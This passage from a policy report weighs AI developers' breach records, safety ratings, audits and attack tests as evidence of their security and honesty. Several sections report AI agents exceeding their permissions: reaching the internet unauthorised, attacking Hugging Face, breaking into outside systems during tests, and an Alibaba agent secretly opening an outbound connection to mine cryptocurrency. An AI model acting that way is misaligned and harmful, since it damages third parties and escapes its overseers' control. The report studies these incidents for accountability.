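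Staging also doesn't help a developer that fears looking worse than its silent rivals. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The company that discloses bears most of the burden, while everyone else can learn from its mistakes. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. This gives companies a reason to join, but withholding an urgent warning from one that refuses could leave a dangerous model easier to steal. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer at risk, and only less urgent lessons should be reserved for participants.

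Developers could also adopt the same disclosure policy on the same day, so that none has to go first. The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural place to agree on one, because its legal arrangements already let members exchange security information without breaking competition law. xAI is not a member and would have to join separately.

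## Ratings and reviews: how to weigh a developer's breach record

Until developers adopt a disclosure policy, outsiders such as customers and officials have to judge them on whatever is already public. Several organisations score AI companies, but the scores mostly measure what companies have published about their safety and security, and past breaches barely affect them. The scores are therefore less helpful than they seem as a substitute for reading about individual breaches.

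### What the existing ratings measure

AI Lab Watch was a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, maintained until September 2025. It used public information to score seven companies on what they were doing about extreme risks. One category asked whether a company was preparing to protect its model weights and code from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Another asked whether the company shared information about incidents, risks and its models' abilities. The scores in July 2025 were:

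| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI | Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for extreme security (12% of the total) | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks (8% of the total) | 35% | 13% | 32% | 28% | 0% |
| Overall score | 27% | 21% | 17% | 3% | 1% to 5% |

The security standard was so demanding that nearly every company scored zero, so the scores do not show which companies could stop a criminal gang. Security scores also had little effect on the overall result, contributing about 0.4 of Anthropic's 27 points, compared with 2.8 for sharing information. Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as largely judgement calls.

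Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used narrower tests in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They looked for published evidence that sixteen companies had kept the voluntary commitments on AI they made in 2023 and 2024, including one to protect unreleased model weights. For weights, they asked whether each company had described its cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights, and they scored each answer one or zero.

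The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, compared with 53% across all the commitments. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero for protecting weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned eight points between them, out of a possible 48 for all the companies.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found the weights unprotected. A company may have security reasons for not describing its defences, and some of the 16 do little model development. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The theft from OpenAI's staff forum therefore could not lower its score, even though newspapers had covered it in July 2024, and OpenAI came first overall with 83%.

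The most recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, before the summer's break-ins by AI models. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume their official reports are true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey.

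One of the index's indicators covers whether companies report serious incidents, including near misses, to governments, other companies or the public. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. It still received a B- for information sharing, because that grade combines ten indicators, and most of them concern other matters, such as whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a company would disclose a breach.

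Past breaches can also count, under a new indicator for major safety incidents. The institute lists an unprotected database at DeepSeek and the theft of 450 code repositories from Mistral. It lists no breach of OpenAI's or Anthropic's own systems, although the 2023 forum theft and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview were both public by June. Readers could wrongly conclude that only the weaker companies suffer breaches. The reviewers also choose their own weights for the indicators, so outsiders cannot tell how much any incident changed a grade.

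| Rating | Tests security itself? | Rates published claims? | Rates candour? | Do past breaches count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | No | Yes | Yes | No category for them, though sharing incidents earned credit |
| White House study | No | Yes | Partly, through promises to share information | No |
| AI Safety Index | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the list has gaps |

The ratings also overlap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria for its own grades on frameworks, and it also draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. A company may therefore do well in all of these ratings because several raters have read the same documents.

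Those documents may not claim much about security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* examines companies' safety claims and concludes that the companies either do not claim to be secure against hacker groups or make dubious claims that they are.

Small changes in grades mean little. OpenAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* fell from a C+ in 2025 to a C in 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, and the institute had changed some reviewers and indicators.

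### Reading a record one entry at a time

Each breach is evidence about the defences that someone got past, so an outsider can learn more by reading a company's incidents one by one. Seven questions cover most of what an incident can reveal.

| Question | Mainly evidence about | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder reach? | Security | How many safeguards still protected the most valuable assets |
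| How long did the access last? | Security | Time from first access until the company cut it off |
| Who found it? | Security | Whether the company's own monitoring worked |
| How quickly did each audience hear? | Honesty | Time from the company's discovery until it told victims, officials and the public |
| Did the account hold up? | Honesty, sometimes security | Whether the company knew that a statement was wrong |
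| Did the cause recur? | Security | The same weakness in a later incident, after the company had time to fix it |
| Was disclosure voluntary, required or forced? | Honesty | Whether the public would have found out anyway |

A rating should separate the time a developer takes to notice a breach from the time it then takes to report it. The public learned of the break-in at Services Australia after 97 days, but OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed it for most of that time, which is evidence of poor monitoring. Only the time it then took to tell the agency bears on its honesty. Treating the whole delay as concealment would judge OpenAI's honesty too harshly and overlook its weak monitoring.

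A company's incorrect account of a breach needs similar care. Microsoft's lack of logs about the theft of its signing key was a security failure, but the company also raised doubts about its honesty by knowingly leaving an unsupported explanation uncorrected.

Voluntary disclosure is the best evidence of honesty, because the company could have stayed silent. A disclosure required by law shows only that the company obeyed the law. A company deserves little credit for confirming what a newspaper has already printed, though an accurate and complete reply is still better than an evasive one. A company that tells the police promptly should not lose credit for delaying its public announcement to protect the investigation.

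DeepSeek's exposed database shows that one incident can rate well on some questions and badly on others. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could open the database without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations and digital keys. The Future of Life Institute notes that the database was secured within about half an hour of Wiz's warning, but that DeepSeek never replied to the researchers. The exposure was a serious security failure, the repair was fast, and DeepSeek's silence counts against its openness. This account leaves out how long the database was open and whether criminals had copied it, so those answers should stay blank.

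An outsider should judge a developer's security and honesty separately, because a careless but honest company and a careful but secretive one could get the same average score. A customer should treat the two companies differently. If the honest company says that a breach did not affect the customer, the customer can believe it. The secretive company may have fewer breaches, but the customer has no good way to find out.

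It also helps to note whether each answer comes from an independent source or only from the company. An unknown answer should make the judgement less certain and never count as a good one.

### Allowing for size, attackers and the law

A bigger company has more staff, suppliers and computers, so attackers have more ways in. A developer that runs more tests also gives its models more opportunities to misbehave. Anthropic searched its old tests and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. OpenAI has reported more than 80 incidents and is reviewing billions of runs. If 80 incidents came from just one billion runs, the rate would be one per 12.5 million.

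The incident figures for OpenAI and Anthropic can't be compared fairly, because Anthropic searched only hacking tests, in which a model looks for ways to break in, whereas OpenAI's incidents also include some from ordinary research tasks. OpenAI looks about 27 times worse than Anthropic by number of incidents, but more than 250 times better by incidents per run. A fair comparison would need the number of similar tests at each company and a shared definition of an incident, and neither is available.

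No developer publishes a useful count of the serious attacks against it. Outsiders can partly make up for this by considering how capable the successful attacker was. A breach by a small team within a day is more worrying than one by a foreign intelligence agency after a year of trying, because even a company that attracts many attackers should be able to stop the weak ones.

The weight given to a breach record also depends on whether the developer has a duty to disclose. Anthropic is now a listed company, so it deserves less credit for announcing an incident that matters to investors, and its silence about such incidents is somewhat more reassuring than a privately owned developer's.

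The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. If a developer in one of the other countries reported nothing, it may have had no suitable authority to tell, though it could still have told the victims.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's records

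The table applies the questions to the main incidents at both developers.

| Incident | Security | Honesty | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: theft from staff forum, 2023 | Poor; length of access unknown | Poor; it told neither the public nor the FBI | Forced by a newspaper |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Poor; earlier warnings did not prevent it | Mixed; it admitted responsibility quickly, but its first account was misleading | The victim announced the attack, then OpenAI admitted responsibility |
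| OpenAI: Services Australia | Poor; apparently unnoticed for 54 days | Mixed; it told a victim that had not noticed, but late and with an error | The prime minister, after OpenAI told the agency |
| OpenAI: Hacktron's intrusion | Poor defences but a fast repair | Little evidence | The researchers |
| OpenAI: hidden recorder | Good; staff found it in about two days | Good; it told the FBI | Prosecutors, then OpenAI confirmed it |
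| Anthropic: Claude Code release | Poor; a careless mistake | Little evidence, since the code was already public | By accident |
| Anthropic: use of Mythos Preview | Poor; it probably missed two weeks of use | Little evidence | Forced by a news report |
| Anthropic: break-ins during tests | Poor; it missed the earliest for about three months | Good; it told victims that had not noticed | Voluntary |
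| Anthropic: Cathedral's intrusion | Mixed; monitoring caught some of it | Little evidence | Forced by a newspaper |

OpenAI's security record is weak, mainly because similar problems recurred. In both the forum theft and Hacktron's intrusion, a single foothold exposed a great deal of internal material, though the two may have begun differently. OpenAI also saw its agents reach the internet without permission weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

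OpenAI deserves some credit for its repairs, including responding quickly to Hacktron and reportedly moving engineers to security work. But it has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether the changes have solved the problem of broad internal access.

OpenAI has become more honest since 2023. It admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack soon after tracing it and let outside investigators examine what its agents had done. But its first statements about Hugging Face and Services Australia both gave too favourable a picture. Outsiders can generally believe OpenAI when it reports bad news about itself, but should wait for a later account before relying on the reassuring details.

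Anthropic's security record is also weak. Other companies' systems contributed to several of its incidents, but Anthropic is responsible for choosing and checking its suppliers. In its favour, its own software withstood Cathedral's first attempts.

Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins during its tests is the best evidence of honesty in either record, because the victims had noticed nothing and no law clearly required a public announcement. Its admission in August that its security fell short against state hackers also counts in its favour. Anthropic deserves somewhat less credit because OpenAI's earlier disclosure had made silence riskier. It has also left questions unanswered about its stock-market filing and about when it noticed the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

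On this evidence, Anthropic has a modest lead in honesty, mainly because of that one disclosure and because OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 theft. But Anthropic's record before 2026 is nearly empty, and outsiders can't tell whether the company had no serious breaches, missed them or kept them secret.

The records do not show which company is more secure. The reviews that the Financial Times reported in December placed both at about the same level, and those reviews are better evidence of current security than the incidents. Neither record shows whether a foreign state has copied a model's weights or how far back either company can search its logs.

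Other developers' cleaner records do not prove that they are safer. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit by Same Evaluation*, reported that the contractor Irregular would not say whether its faulty tests had affected other clients, and that no law requires those clients to search their old records.

### Objections to using the record

Companies that disclose more may look worse in safety ratings. Alibaba's researchers reported in a paper that, during training, an AI agent had opened a hidden connection out of the company's network and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute now lists this among Alibaba's major safety incidents, but it would not list a similar incident that a rival had kept secret.

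Judging honesty and security separately reduces this unfairness, because a voluntary disclosure counts in favour of a company's honesty even when it counts against its security. An outsider comparing two companies' security can also leave out incidents that one of them found through a search the other has not made. The remaining incidents would probably have come out without the company's help. OpenAI has three of these (the forum theft, the attack on Hugging Face and Hacktron's intrusion), and so does Anthropic (the Claude Code release, Mythos Preview and Cathedral's intrusion).

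Such small numbers make any ranking unreliable. Suppose that two equally secure companies, facing equal attacks, have six known breaches between them. Chance alone would produce a split of four to two or wider about 69% of the time. Only a split of six to nil would be surprising, with a probability of about 3%. Outsiders should therefore avoid ranking developers by the number of breaches. They can still learn from a single well-documented incident which safeguard failed and how the company reacted.

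Even a perfect breach record cannot show that a developer's weights are safe from a determined state, because an intelligence agency might have got in where smaller teams could not, and left no trace. A known breach is stronger evidence that a developer is vulnerable to states, because if a small team can read its internal messages, an intelligence agency probably could too.

An old breach may also be weak evidence about a company's present defences. Google, for example, rebuilt its login systems in response to its 2009 breach. A breach should count for less once the company has explained the repair and an outsider has tested it, but it should keep most of its weight if the company merely says it has fixed the problem. Evidence about a company's honesty also becomes weaker when new managers take over, as at Uber, or when the company adopts a disclosure policy and follows it.

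### What audits and attack tests add

In an authorised attack test, a company lets outsiders try to break in under agreed rules. An audit usually checks documents, systems and staff interviews against a set of requirements. Both can provide evidence missing from the public record.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public breach record | Which defences have failed and how the company behaved | Breaches that nobody noticed or disclosed |
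| Audit | Whether controls exist, staff follow them and public statements match internal records | Ways in that the auditors did not consider |
| Attack test | Whether a particular team can get in now, and whether anyone notices | What a stronger or more patient attacker could do |
| Search of old logs | Incidents the company missed at the time | Intruders who left no trace, and periods without logs |

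Tests are most useful when monitoring staff do not know that a test is under way. Suppose testers make 20 separate attempts to move towards a developer's model weights, and the staff notice 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but with only 20 attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

An auditor could then examine the company's internal incident log. If the company had noticed five real breaches and disclosed three, its disclosure rate would be 60%. If its detection rate were also 60%, the five noticed breaches would suggest that about eight happened, with a plausible range of roughly six to 14, compared with three in the public record. The calculation assumes that real intruders are as easy to notice as the testers, so it would still undercount breaches by the most skilled spies.

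A test in which the attackers fail to break in is much weaker evidence than one in which they succeed. Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, which suggests that the software can resist a capable small team for that long. This doesn't show how it would hold up against 100 specialists with a year to work. Testers can also miss the easiest way in if the rules exclude suppliers, so the company should publish the scope, the time allowed and what the testers knew at the start.

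Existing audit promises are narrower than they sound. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's safety framework calls for regular independent audits of the security around its more dangerous models, while those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audit function. Anthropic's roughly annual review will check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its procedures without finding out whether an attacker could get past them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor will check compliance with the state's law, which does not require developers to report stolen weights until someone has been hurt.

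Audits also need the company's cooperation, whereas victims, journalists and prosecutors can add to a breach record without it. If an auditor gives a developer a clean report and a newspaper then reveals a breach that the developer had known about, outsiders have reason to doubt both the developer and the auditor.
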